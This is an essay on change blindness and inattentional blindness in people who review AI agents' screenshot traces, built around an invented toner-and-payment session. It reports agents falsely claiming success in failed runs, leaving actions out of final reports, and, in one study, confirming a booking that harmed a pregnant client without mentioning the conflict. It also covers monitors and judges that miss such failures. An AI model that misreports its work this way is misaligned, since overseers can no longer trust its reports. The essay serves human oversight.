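# Change blindness when people review sequences of agent screenshots

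## What a reviewer of agent screenshots is asked to notice

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out a task by reading the screen, clicking and typing. People use these agents to fill in forms, book appointments, buy things and move data between programs. Many agents leave behind a series of screenshots that a person can page through afterwards to check the work.

When two views of a scene differ in one detail and something briefly interrupts the viewer between them, people often miss the difference, even if it is large. Psychologists call this change blindness. A person paging through screenshots may miss a wrong quantity or a wrong payee for the same reason, though some serious errors involve no change between screenshots.

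### How an agent produces a sequence of frames

The agent works in a loop, which OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes in five steps. The developer's software sends the model a task, and the model returns a list of actions, such as clicks, typing or scrolling. The software runs them in order, captures the updated screen and sends the screenshot back. This repeats until the model returns no more actions, and any text in its last reply is the final answer. Google's *Computer use* describes the same loop, with a new screenshot after each action. The model usually receives more than the latest screenshot. In the setup described in *CANDID* (2026), at each step it receives the instruction, the current screenshot and a history of earlier screenshots and replies.

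Each saved screenshot is a frame. The frames, together with any action descriptions, summaries and the final answer, make up the trace.

Screenshots capture only moments in an agent's session, so a reviewer can miss what changes between them. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for its Claude models, gives an example in which the model returns three actions at once: click into a field, type some text, and take a screenshot. Because only the third action produces an image, a reviewer sees the page before the click and after the typing, but nothing in between. If a list of suggestions opened during the typing and the agent picked from it within the same batch, no screenshot would show the list.

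### Why anyone looks at the frames

Reviewers need to look at the screenshots because the agent's final message is unreliable. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld, a standard benchmark with automatic scoring. The agent's mean score was 82.9, above the human reference of 72.4, but it failed to complete 71 of the tasks in full. In 64 of those 71 runs (90%), it finished by claiming success, and 61 of those false claims mentioned no obstacle. Of the other seven runs, six ran out of steps and one was stopped by a content filter, so no failed run ended with the agent reporting failure.

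For someone who has just received a "done" message, the share of success claims that are false matters more. The agent claimed success 331 times and was wrong 64 of those times, or about one in five. On the same tasks, more than half of a much weaker open model's success claims were false.

These figures come from two agents and one benchmark, and Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate deception. The 90% figure will not be exactly the same for other agents, but the tendency also appears elsewhere. In *CANDID*, claiming success prematurely and repeating the same action endlessly account for most failures in nearly every setting. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes acts as if its actions had succeeded without checking the results.

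Final reports also leave things out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' closing messages with logs of their actions in 5,851 real sessions. The messages referred to about one action in eleven. The study looked at coding agents, not agents reviewed through screenshots, and leaving actions out is not in itself a fault, since a report that listed every click would be unreadable.

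Some omissions are worse than others. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SEAM*, built tasks in which every screen is harmless and only the combination is a problem. In one, a booking page describes a hot tub at 40 °C, and a separate client record notes that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Several models wrote the conflict into their own reasoning, confirmed the booking regardless, and then reported success without a word about it. (The proprietary models in the test did far better, completing the harmful action in at most 3.6% of runs, though some of them managed this partly by leaving harmless work undone.)

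Software can do some of the checking. Kumar and colleagues built a monitor that raises an alarm at signs of struggle, such as long runs and repeated changes of approach. At a setting that kept false alarms under 10%, it caught 61% of the failures in tasks spanning several applications, 22% of those in the browser and none in document editing. The failures it missed tended to be short, smooth runs that ended with a confident wrong claim, and they conclude that such cases need a separate check when the agent claims success.

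Models that judge whole traces have trouble here too. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for such judges, includes a failed run whose record looks like a completed task, and several judges accepted it. In an example from *AgentHorizon* (2026), another test of automatic judges, Claude Opus 4.7 passed a run in which the agent published changelog text nobody had asked for. It is therefore still useful for a person to review the screenshots.

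### The toner order

In an invented session of 40 frames, an office manager tells an agent to order 12 toner cartridges from Northgate Office Supplies and pay the supplier's open invoice. The agent uses the supplier's shop in frames 1 to 22 and the bank's website in frames 23 to 40. It then reports that it has done both tasks, but three things have gone wrong.

- **Error (a), the quantity.** In frame 9 the agent has typed 12 into the quantity box. In frame 15 the cart page has reloaded after the agent entered a delivery address, and the box holds 21. It stays at 21, and the order goes through for 21 cartridges.
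- **Error (b), the payee.** In frame 27 the agent has typed the first letters of the name into the payee field and picked "Northgate Office Services" from the autocomplete list. The right name was one line higher.
- **Error (c), the repeat payment.** The payment form has a "repeat monthly" box, and the box already has a tick in it when the form opens in frame 24. The agent never touches it. The tick is still there when the payment goes out in frame 38.

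Forty frames is fairly long for a job like this, but not unrealistic. Zhou and colleagues' tasks required at least 10 to 12 steps. The agent that Kumar and colleagues tested averaged about 19 actions per task, with a limit of 100 steps.

The errors are also ordinary. *AgentHorizon* lists mistakes such as using the wrong input, overlooking a constraint in the instruction and doing something nobody requested. The wrong payee is an example of the first, and the monthly payment is an example of the last.

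*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with an error similar to (a). Agents booked clinic appointments in a system that changed a session's location after the agent had received it. Claude Opus 5 got 0 of 16 bookings right when the confirmation step added no information, 2 of 16 when it included a reminder to check the source, and 15 of 16 when it displayed the current location. In that experiment the application's own record changed, whereas in the toner order a page reload changes something the agent had entered. In both cases the agent goes ahead with a value that was correct earlier but no longer is.

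### Two kinds of blindness

*Change blindness and inattentional blindness* (Jensen, Yao and colleagues, 2011) defines change blindness as the failure to notice an obvious change, and inattentional blindness as the failure to notice the existence of an unexpected item. In both cases, the missed change or item is easy to see once someone points it out, so misses caused by poor eyesight or tiny print do not count.

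Rensink (2009), in *Attention*, illustrates change blindness with a discovery by film editors in the early twentieth century. If the hero left on one side of the screen while another character entered on the other, the audience's eyes swept across the picture, and almost anything could change during the sweep. Viewers often missed even a blatant change of costume. The example of inattentional blindness comes from flight simulators, where pilots who concentrated on instructions projected over their view of the outside world often failed to see an aircraft that had unexpectedly rolled out onto the runway in front of them.

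To notice that the costume has changed, a viewer has to remember something of the first one, because nothing is wrong with the second on its own. A pilot can see the aircraft without any such comparison, just by attending to the runway. In Rensink's terms, missing the costume change is change blindness, which concerns the transitions between things, and missing the aircraft is inattentional blindness, which concerns their presence.

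Warnings also reduce inattentional blindness more than change blindness. Telling people that a change is coming, or even letting them practise, does not help them much to see it. Inattentional blindness depends heavily on surprise and usually drops considerably once people know that something extra may appear. A reviewer of agent frames falls between these cases, because they know there may be an error but don't know what it will look like.

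### Differences and departures

"Checking the screenshots" involves two separate jobs, as the toner errors show. The reviewer has to notice when one frame differs from another, and also when what is on the screen doesn't match what the user asked for.

A reviewer can catch error (a) by seeing 12 become 21 between frames 14 and 15. They can also catch it without comparing frames, by reading 21 in frame 20 and recalling that the manager asked for 12. But the quantity was right at first, so someone who checks it in frame 9 has no particular reason to read it again. If they don't, they can catch the error only by noticing the change.

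The frames also differ with error (b), but noticing the difference barely helps the reviewer. A payee field is supposed to go from empty to full, and choosing the correct payee would have changed the same spot by about the same amount. The reviewer has to read the name and compare it with the name in the instruction.

In error (c), the tick first appears in frame 24 along with the rest of the form, and the box looks the same in every later frame. Even perfect change detection would not help a reviewer catch it. Difference marking, which puts boxes or colour over whatever has changed since the last frame, would not single out the tick. The instruction helps little because it never mentions repeat payments, so the reviewer has to work out that "pay the invoice" means pay it once.

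Most differences between frames are not errors. A 40-frame session contains 39 steps from one frame to the next, and nearly all of them change something because the agent was working. Only two introduce a toner error by changing a value. Reviewers therefore have to judge which differences are wrong as well as notice them. In the usual laboratory task, two pictures are identical except for one alteration, so finding any difference is the right answer.

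Some departures can't be seen in a single frame. When Zhou and colleagues showed human annotators single pages from the harmful versions of their tasks, the annotators flagged 2 of 144. Similar annotators who were given the full facts would not have carried out the request in any of 144 judgments. So checking each frame separately, however carefully, would miss nearly all of these cases. Error (b) would be of this type if the manager had written only "pay the supplier" and the correct name had appeared on an invoice ten frames earlier.

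Missing the jump from 12 to 21 as the page reloads is change blindness in the ordinary sense. Missing the tick could be inattentional blindness, if the reviewer was busy with the amount and the payee and never noticed the box. But the reviewer might also see the tick and think nothing of it, or read "Northgate Office Services" and take it for the right firm. Those are failures of judgment, which neither term covers. A count of missed errors doesn't distinguish these causes, although they would need different remedies.

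Rensink (2005), in *Change Blindness*, distinguishes watching a change happen from inferring afterwards that something has changed, which can rest on comparing the present view with memory. Comparing two separate things, such as two frames placed side by side, is different from both. A reviewer may do any of these within a minute, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

### The direct evidence

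Nobody appears to have published an experiment measuring how often people miss changes between frames when they page through an agent's screenshots. The closest work, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), reports three studies of 12 people each using Magentic-UI, an agent whose interface pairs a text log with screenshots. In one food order, the log listed three added items but the browser had added only two, and the participant believed the log. In the second study, several participants did not open all the screenshots offered as evidence. These misses matter, but they don't show whether someone who had looked at both frames would have seen the difference.

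Two other experiments are less directly relevant. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), researchers tracked the gaze of 36 participants as they worked with an agent on programming tasks. The participants were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent live on pages with manipulative designs, a category that includes pre-ticked boxes. They avoided more of these designs than people working alone but were less aware of them, because their attention narrowed to the path the agent was taking. This may bear on error (c), though watching an agent live is a different task from paging through its screenshots afterwards.

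## Laboratory experiments on changes between two pictures

Psychologists have learned most of what they know about missed changes by showing people two versions of a photograph. In the usual method, the flicker task, the two versions alternate with a short blank between them until the viewer finds the difference. Of the three toner errors, only (a), the changed quantity, resembles this task.

### The flicker task

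In *To Have Seen or Not to Have Seen*, Rensink (2018) traces the method to a 1992 conference talk by John Grimes, then a student at the University of Illinois. Grimes reported that people fail to notice large changes to photographs when the changes happen while their eyes are moving. He tracked the eyes with fast cameras and changed the picture as they moved. Rensink's laboratory could not afford similar equipment, but he reasoned that an eye movement gives the retina a picture, a blur, and then another picture, and that a blank screen could replace the blur. He hoped this would delay people in noticing the change by about a second, but the first colleague to try the prototype kept looking for much longer.

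In *To See or Not to See*, Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997) used 48 colour photographs of real scenes. In each, one thing moved, changed colour, or appeared and disappeared. Each image stayed up for 240 milliseconds, followed by a grey blank for 80. Viewers saw the original twice, then the altered version twice, in a repeating cycle, so the picture switched every 640 milliseconds. Ten people took part in each experiment. They knew which kinds of change to expect and had practised on six examples. They pressed a key when they saw the change and then described it, which ruled out guessing. A trial ended after 60 seconds if they had found nothing.

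The researchers also tested whether it matters what changes. They asked five other people to describe each scene briefly. They classed anything that at least three of the five mentioned as being of central interest, and anything that nobody mentioned as being of marginal interest. The marginal changes were on average a little larger than the central ones (22 square degrees of the visual field against 18), so they should have been slightly easier to find based on size alone.

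Changes were much harder to find when blanks separated the two pictures. Viewers needed an average of 17.1 alternations (10.9 seconds) to find a marginal change and 7.3 alternations (4.7 seconds) to find a central one. For some pictures, they needed more than 80 alternations, about 50 seconds, to find a change that was obvious once they had seen it. Viewers took 10.4 seconds to notice that a railing behind some people had shifted by three degrees, but 2.6 seconds to notice that a helicopter in another scene had shifted by about the same distance. Without the blanks, they needed only 1.4 alternations (0.9 seconds), whether the change was central or marginal.

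Rensink and his co-authors tested whether people were slow to notice changes because 240 milliseconds is too short to store a picture in memory. They filled in the blanks between identical images, so that each version stayed up without interruption for 560 milliseconds, but people found the changes hardly any faster.

Another possible explanation is that flicker makes things hard to see. The researchers tested this by showing a cue of one or two words for three seconds before the pictures started. People found the change far more quickly when the cue named the part that was going to change. When the cues were always right, the gap between central and marginal changes shrank until it was no longer significant. When only half the cues were right, the wrong ones slowed people down slightly, though not significantly. So the objects were visible, but without a valid cue people didn't know where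 to look.

A reviewer of agent frames often has something like a valid cue. The manager's instruction mentions 12 cartridges, which directs the reviewer to the quantity. It doesn't mention the delivery address, so if the address changed between two frames, the reviewer would be like the viewers who had no cue.

### Why a blank hides a change

A sudden change normally produces a transient, a brief local flash or motion signal. If the rest of the picture is still, the transient draws attention to the change almost at once, and the viewer doesn't need to have memorised anything.

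When a blank separates the two pictures, the whole picture disappears and then comes back, which produces strong transients everywhere. The change still contributes to the transient at its own location, but that transient is no stronger than those elsewhere in the picture, and nothing directs attention to it.

The viewer then has to search. They pick an object, hold it in mind across the blank, and check whether it has changed. If it hasn't, they move on to another. People tend to start with whatever interests them, which would explain why they found the helicopter before the railing. The search is slow because memory limits how much they can check at once. Rensink estimates that a person can see changes in about four items, or groups of items, at a time.

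Suppose this limit applies to a shopping cart page with 30 separate values, labels and buttons. A reviewer who flips from one frame to the next can check about four of them per flip, so checking the whole page would take seven or eight flips. Participants in the flicker task get those extra flips automatically because the pictures keep alternating. A reviewer gets them only by paging back and forth, and has no obvious reason to do that unless something already looks wrong.

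### Varying the interruption

Another possible explanation was that people do build a detailed mental picture of a scene, but the flicker damages it. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (2000) tested this with the same 48 photographs in *On the Failure to Detect Changes in Scenes Across Brief Interruptions*.

In the first experiment, viewers saw the original picture for eight seconds before the flicker started and were told to remember as much of it as they could. They were no faster at finding any type of change than people without a preview. If this carries over to screenshots, carefully studying the whole of frame 14 would not make it much easier to see what is different in frame 15.

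The researchers then varied the length of the blank. People found the change faster with a 40-millisecond blank than with an 80-millisecond one, but still slower than with no blank. The number of alternations they needed did not differ significantly between 80 and 160 milliseconds. Each alternation lasts longer with the longer blank, so viewers seem to check a fixed number of things per switch, however long the switch takes. At 320 milliseconds they needed somewhat more alternations, though the slowdown was significant only for marginal changes. The researchers suspected that a short-lived visual memory was starting to fade, and acknowledged that the results fit either explanation.

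The colour of the blank made little difference. Black or white blanks hid changes about as well as grey ones, even though they produce a bigger jump in brightness. A red blank made only colour changes of marginal interest harder to find, perhaps because it swamps the colour signal, whereas a grey blank leaves a little of it intact.

The last experiment did away with the blank. At the moment of the switch, six small chequered patches flashed on top of the picture for 80 milliseconds, and none of them covered the part that changed. The change happened in plain view, and people were still slower to find it than when nothing interrupted them:

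| What happened at the switch | Central interest | Marginal interest |
|---|---|---|
| Blank screen (80 ms) | 7.3 alternations | 17.1 alternations |
| Six small patches elsewhere | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Nothing | about 1.4 | about 1.4 |

For marginal changes, the patches added about 3.8 alternations, roughly the time needed to check seven things one after another. Rensink and colleagues suggest that viewers looked at each of the six patches before they got to the change. Distraction explains this result much more easily than damage to an inner picture does, because nothing had disturbed the part of the image that changed.

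I would expect something similar in a cart page, where other things change along with the quantity.

Between frames 14 and 15, the delivery address has been filled in, and a delivery charge and a new total may well have appeared too. A conscientious reviewer will want to read these legitimate changes, so they are more distracting than chequered patches.

### Changes with no interruption

In *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) tested whether people can miss a change without any distraction. One group watched one photograph dissolve into another over 12 seconds, so that a chimney, for instance, slowly faded from a roof. Another group saw the first photograph for 11.25 seconds, then a grey screen for 0.25 seconds, then the altered photograph. Both groups knew something would change and had to click on it.

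When the change added or removed an object, people found 64% of the gradual changes and 57% of the interrupted ones, which is not a significant difference. A third group, who saw one picture from each pair and guessed what might change, picked the right place 16% of the time, so some of the successes were probably luck. When the researchers swapped the pictures instantly with no blank, nine other viewers found 97% of the changes, so the changes themselves were easy to see.

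People found fewer colour changes when the colour shifted gradually in view (31%) than when a blank separated the two pictures (41%). With an instant swap they found 92%. Simons and his co-authors tentatively suggest that people watching a gradual change expect it to catch their eye and so don't try to memorise the picture, whereas people who expect a blank know they will have to remember it. One participant in a pilot study came up with the strategy of studying the picture, shutting her eyes until the fade was over, and then looking for what was different.

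*A novel semi automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli* points out that researchers have studied gradual changes much less than the classic kind. Gradual changes are also less relevant here, because agent frames don't fade into one another. The group with the blank was closer to someone paging through screenshots. They had a long look at one picture, then a short gap and a single switch, and they missed about four in ten of the added or removed objects.

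### Overwritten, or stored and never compared

To explain why the search depends so heavily on attention, Rensink and colleagues proposed in 1997 that attention keeps an object in a fairly durable memory and that new input overwrites everything else. They pointed out that a trace of a picture normally lasts about 300 milliseconds after the picture has gone, much longer than their 80-millisecond blank. If the old trace had survived the arrival of the new picture, viewers could have spotted a moved object by seeing it in two places at once, but they evidently couldn't. When the cues were wrong, having attended to objects earlier in the search did not seem to help either.

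Alternatively, people may remember much of the detail in the earlier picture but miss changes because they never compare it with what is now on the screen.

The two accounts lead to different predictions. Suppose someone looks at a notepad on a desk and then at a lamp, and a different notepad replaces the first while they attend to the lamp. If new input overwrites whatever they are not attending to, they should not notice the swap, even when they look back, and should do badly if later asked which notepad they saw. If the detail is still in memory, they should sometimes notice the swap when they look back, and should do well on the later question.

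In the experiment reported in *Accurate Visual Memory for Previously Attended Objects in Natural Scenes* (Hollingworth and Henderson, 2002), twelve students each viewed 36 computer-generated scenes for 20 seconds per scene while a device tracked their eyes. In the main condition, after a student had looked at a chosen object, the software replaced it while the student's eyes were moving to something on the other side of the scene. The replacement was either a different kind of object or another example of the same kind, such as a different notepad.

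The students noticed 51.1% of the swaps to a different kind of object and 28.4% of the swaps to another object of the same kind. On trials where nothing changed, they reported a change 9.1% of the time. They usually noticed late, 5.7 seconds after the swap on average, and 93% of the time they noticed while looking at the object again or just afterwards. If they had not looked at the object before the swap, they reported a change no more often than when nothing had changed.

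In the memory test, 5 to 30 minutes later, the students saw two versions of a scene and had to say which one they had seen before. They chose correctly 93.1% of the time when the versions contained different kinds of object and 80.6% of the time when they contained different examples of the same kind. Guessing would give 50%.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that detail disappears as soon as attention moves on. In *To see and remember*, Hollingworth, Williams and Henderson (2001) had already found that people sometimes detect changes to objects they are no longer attending to, often well after the change.

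The gap between 28.4% and 80.6% is smaller than it looks, though, because guessing raises the memory score. With two options to choose from, someone who knows the answer for 61% of the objects and guesses the rest will score about 80%. The memory test also marked the object with a green arrow, while nothing pointed to it when the students were looking for changes. But that difference roughly fits the second account, in which people have the information and need a prompt to use it. Looking back at the object was not enough of a prompt by itself, since students who looked at it both before and after the swap still caught only 53.6% of the changes in kind and 29.2% of the changes within a kind.

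Brain recordings support the same conclusion. In *Automatic change detection* (2022), File, Petro and colleagues showed pictures from the 1997 set to 22 people who were doing a different task, watching a small cross in the middle of the screen. The original picture appeared five to eight times, followed by either the original again or the altered version. On average, the altered version produced a different electrical response about 0.3 seconds after it appeared, so the visual system had registered something about the change even though nobody was looking for it. However, the effect varied with the type of change and followed several repetitions of the same picture. In the flicker task, the two versions appear equally often, and File and colleagues conclude that the brain needs a considerable difference in frequency to tell them apart effectively.

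Looking back in 2018, Rensink conceded that although change blindness shows that people are limited in how they represent things that change, it reveals little about how much they can represent of a scene that stays still. He also considers change blindness compatible with long-term memory for scenes.

More recent work has not settled the matter. Wright, Pellaers and deKergommeaux (2024), in *Detecting multiple simultaneous and sequential feature changes*, used 16 coloured lines instead of photographs, which let them control exactly how much a line changed. When only one feature of a line changed (its colour, size or angle), people took 4.5 seconds to find it. When all three changed one after another, they took 3.6 seconds, which suggests that they remembered something of the earlier versions. When all three changed at once, they took 2.5 seconds, perhaps because those memories were incomplete.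 However, three simultaneous changes also make a bigger difference at each switch, which may partly explain the faster time. Wright et al. conclude that both incomplete memories and failed comparisons can cause change blindness.

For someone reviewing screenshots, the disagreement matters mainly after they have looked away from a value. On either account, they have to look at the quantity box again in frame 15 to notice a change. If their visual memory of the value has survived, that second look may be enough, but if it hasn't, they have nothing to compare the box with unless they remember the number itself or page back.

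### Which changes people are slow to find

*Change Blindness Is Influenced by Both Contrast Energy and Subjective Importance* (Zuiderbaan, van Leeuwen and Dumoulin, 2017) reports that people find a change faster when it affects an important part of the picture or alters the contrast more. The researchers gave 60 people a flicker task with greyscale photographs. They based importance on outlines that five people had drawn around the parts of each picture they thought mattered. They measured contrast by how much the variation between light and dark changed within a small area. The median search took 7.1 seconds when a change was low on both, about 5.5 seconds when it was high on one, and 1.9 seconds when it was high on both. The combination helped more than the two separate effects would suggest.

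In earlier experiments by Simons and colleagues, contrast was unrelated to detection when objects were added or removed, and when colours changed across a blank, people found the lower-contrast changes more often. Neither the size of a change nor the amount of colour change reliably predicted whether people found it. Differences in method could explain why the two studies disagree about contrast. Zuiderbaan and her co-authors balanced their pictures for size, brightness and position and timed a search that could last up to four minutes, whereas Simons and his co-authors looked for correlations across an uncontrolled set of photographs that people saw change once. People may therefore overlook even a large or high-contrast change.

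Similarity between the old and new versions also slows people down. In Wright and colleagues' experiments, people took 2.7 seconds to find a line that had turned by 90 degrees and 2.9 seconds to find one that had turned by 45 degrees. In another experiment, they took 5.6 seconds when one feature changed, 4.2 when two did and 3.6 when three did. By these standards, a 12 that becomes 21 is hard to spot, because the digits, font and colour are the same and the amount of light and dark in the box hardly changes.

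People are generally quicker to spot something that has appeared than something that has disappeared. In *Behavioural and electrophysiological modulations of onset primacy in visual change detection*, Qiu, Lowe and colleagues (2025) showed people a photograph of small objects on a round table, a blank for a tenth of a second, and then the same table with one object added or removed. People had to say which side had changed. Those without special training took 469 milliseconds for an appearance and 577 for a disappearance. In another group, who had practised mainly on disappearances and been told to prioritise them, the gap was 69 milliseconds instead of 108.

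This difference is in speed and doesn't show that people miss more disappearances. Both groups were right at least 96% of the time in both conditions, with only six to nine objects on the table. In Simons and colleagues' busier photographs, people found 58% of the additions and 62% of the deletions, but the difference wasn't reliable. There is some reason to think a reviewer would be slower to notice a line disappearing from an order than a line appearing in it, but little reason to think they would miss it more often.

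The effect of several simultaneous changes depends on whether they belong to the same object. Wright and his co-authors found that a changed line was easier to find when several of its features changed at once. Changes to separate objects instead compete for about four places, and a reviewer who notices the new delivery charge still has to find the wrong quantity. The flicker task is a poor guide to such cases because it makes only one change per picture.

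### How well people think they would do

People greatly overestimate how well they notice changes. In 2000 Levin, Momen, Drivdahl and Simons reported that most people they asked believed they would notice changes that viewers very rarely detect. Later experiments found the same overconfidence when a long delay separated the two views, and when people judged from videos of the changes instead of still pictures.

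In *Change blindness blindness*, participants missed more changes when they weren't looking for them, especially in complex scenes. Yet participants predicted that looking for changes would make no difference.

People who assume that any important change will catch their eye have little reason to recheck a value, so this assumption could affect how they review as well as how they rate themselves afterwards. It may also have led people to do worse on the gradual colour changes. It also means that "I would have noticed" is weak evidence that a trace contained no error, even from someone who looked at every frame.

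### From photographs to form fields

The times from the flicker task, such as the 10.9 seconds for a marginal change, don't measure how often someone would miss a change in a single switch. Participants see the change repeatedly, and nearly all of them eventually find it. Zuiderbaan and colleagues recorded a 97% success rate when people had up to four minutes. The Simons experiment with one blank provides better figures for a single switch, with people missing 43% of the added or removed objects and 59% of the colour changes. Even those participants had an advantage over a reviewer, because they knew that each pair was supposed to contain exactly one change.

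Digits are also far smaller than anything that changed in these photographs. A two-digit number 4 millimetres wide and 3 millimetres high, seen from 57 centimetres, covers about 0.12 square degrees. The average marginal change in the 1997 pictures covered 22 square degrees, more than 180 times as much. A viewer might notice a missing wall out of the corner of their eye, but must look almost directly at a small number to read it. Hollingworth and Henderson's students hardly ever noticed a change to an object they had not yet looked at, and reviewers should be at least as likely to miss a change to a quantity box they have not yet looked at.

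Changes to numbers should be easier to notice in other respects. The exact position of a railing is hard to put into words, but people can say "twelve" to themselves and remember it across a blank screen or ten frames. Theories in which visual detail is short-lived still allow people to retain what they have recognised, which presumably includes a number they have read.

It isn't clear which of Hollingworth and Henderson's two conditions a changed number resembles. Students caught about half of the swaps when a different kind of object replaced the notepad, and a little over a quarter when another notepad replaced it. Changing 12 to 21 resembles the first kind of swap because it changes the number's value, but it also resembles the second because it barely changes the number's appearance. The results from photographs don't show which matters more.

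Rensink mentions experiments from 1979 in which readers mostly failed to notice when letters switched between upper and lower case during an eye movement. But readers have no reason to keep track of case, because a sentence means the same in capitals. The result may not apply to changes that alter meaning, such as an order for 12 cartridges becoming an order for 21.

Whether a reviewer gets a useful transient depends on the software that displays the frames and on whether the page scrolled or reloaded between them. Without a transient, noticing a change depends heavily on what the reviewer finds interesting, which is hard to predict for a form from experiments with photographs. The 1997 study defined central interest by asking five people to describe a scene. Five people describing the cart page would probably mention the toner and perhaps the total, but might not mention the quantity. Someone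 who had just read the instruction to order 12 cartridges would be more likely to think of the quantity than someone checking the fortieth order of the day.

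## Laboratory experiments on things nobody is looking for

People doing the flicker task know that something will change and spend the whole trial looking for it. Error (c) in the toner order, the ticked "repeat monthly" box, involves no change. In the experiments closest to this case, researchers put something unexpected in plain view while people are busy with another task, then ask them whether they noticed it.

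### A cross, a gorilla and a lung scan

Arien Mack and Irvin Rock described the simplest version of these experiments in their 1998 book *Inattentional Blindness*. A cross appears on a screen for a fifth of a second, and the viewer judges which of its arms is longer. On the fourth trial, an extra shape appears at the same time. According to the summary in *Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999), about 25% of people missed the shape when they were looking at the cross and the shape was slightly to one side. About 75% missed it when it was exactly where they were looking and the cross was off to the side. They typically saw it on a later trial in which they could ignore the cross. People did notice some meaningful items, such as their own name, which they usually saw unless one letter was different.

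Simons and Chabris used a longer and more lifelike scene. In their 75-second films, three players in white shirts and three in black passed basketballs, and each viewer counted one team's passes. After about 45 seconds, a woman with an open umbrella or a woman in a gorilla suit walked through the game and was visible for five seconds. The viewers wrote down their count and then answered up to four increasingly specific questions, ending with whether they had seen a gorilla (or a woman carrying an umbrella) walk across the screen.

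Of the 192 viewers, 46% missed the intruder. Half of them watched a version with semi-transparent, superimposed actors, which made the task harder, but even with ordinary footage 33% missed her. The share who noticed her fell from 64% to 45% when viewers had to count bounced and thrown passes separately. Those who noticed her were not much worse at counting than those who didn't, so they hadn't simply neglected the task.

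People who examine images for a living can also miss things they are not looking for. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small white spots that can be a sign of cancer. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* recounts that the participants scrolled through five sets of CT images, the last of which also contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 did not report the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked directly at its location.

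### What people are set to notice

The gorilla suit was black, and 58% of the people counting the black team's passes noticed the gorilla, compared with 27% of those counting the white team's. The woman with the umbrella wore pale colours that matched neither team, and people were about equally likely to notice her whichever team they were watching. Psychologists use the term "attentional set" for this readiness to notice whatever resembles the things one is looking for.

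Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) show the same effect more starkly in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*. They had people count how often squares of one colour, black or white, bounced off the edges of a rectangle. An extra shape then crossed the display for five seconds. Of the participants, 29% missed the shape when it was the colour they were counting, and 87% missed it when it was the colour they were ignoring.

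It isn't clear whether people pick out what matches their task or suppress what matches everything else. Rensink (2000), in *When Good Observers Go Bad*, favours suppression for displays like these, because in another experiment people were most likely to miss an item similar in brightness to the things they were ignoring. He doubts that this applies to the cross task, where there is nothing to ignore until the extra shape appears. A bank's payment form is more like the basketball game, because it has labels, logos, help links and optional boxes, and someone checking a payee has good reason to ignore nearly all of them.

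Expertise may make people more selective in what they notice. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss the large version. They interpret this as skill at filtering out irrelevant information, which seems reasonable because a gorilla has no bearing on fingerprint analysis. The same filtering would be less welcome in an experienced payments clerk who has learned to skip the optional boxes.

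### Do people who say "no" see nothing?

These miss rates depend on people's answers to a question such as "did you notice anything unusual?" Nartker and colleagues argue that these answers make people look blinder than they are. They ran five experiments with more than 25,000 people in total. In the first, a red line appeared to the left or right during the cross task. Of the 374 people in the analysis, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told them about the line and asked which side it had been on. Sixty-eight of the 107 (64%) got it right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

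People answering a yes/no question have to decide how sure they need to be before they say yes. Someone with a faint impression of a line may say no out of caution, or because admitting they saw it might suggest that they weren't concentrating on the cross. To measure this caution, the researchers also asked people who had been shown nothing extra. In the fifth experiment, where the extra shape was bright orange or green and stayed in view for five seconds, 71% of those shown it said yes, as did about 7% of those who weren't.

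Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgments, separates how well people can tell the two situations apart (*d′*) from how far they lean towards one answer (*c*):

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate) = 0.55 − (−1.45) = 2.0

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)] = −½ (0.55 − 1.45) = 0.45

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, and a positive *c* means a bias towards answering "no". Under the same model, people who perceived the shape equally well and had no bias would have missed it about 16% of the time instead of 29%, but would also have reported a shape that wasn't there about 16% of the time.

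So some of the people who reported noticing nothing were being cautious. *eLife* published the referees' comments and the replies from Nartker and colleagues alongside the paper. One referee reasoned that if 39 of the 107 people guessed the wrong side, about 39 others must have guessed the right side by luck, which leaves 29 who had picked up something. Counting those 29 as having noticed the line lowers the blindness rate from 28.6% to 20.9%. The same correction lowers the rate in the fifth experiment by less than three percentage points.

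Nartker and colleagues reject this arithmetic because it sorts people into those who saw and those who didn't, and they think perception comes in degrees. They may well be right, but people who denied noticing the orange or green shape showed little sensitivity to it. Their *d′* was 0.23 for its shape and 0.12 for its colour. A *d′* of 0.23 corresponds to getting about 55% of two-way choices right.

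Another referee objected that many well-known studies ask more than one question. Simons and Chabris did, and only one viewer who had said no to the first went on to report the intruder. Nartker and colleagues answer that the later questions are also yes/no, and that people may be reluctant to take back what they just said. They also accept that the correct guesses might come from unconscious processing, although they think some degraded awareness is more likely.

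A trace of the tick in a reviewer's visual system makes little difference when they are approving a payment, because a guess about the box that is only slightly better than chance won't stop the payment. Caution could matter more, because a reviewer who half notices the tick but isn't sure it is worth mentioning may not report it.

### When targets are rare

People also miss things they are looking for, and more often when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner first demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in 2005, using displays somewhat like baggage X-rays. Their observers missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% of displays did.

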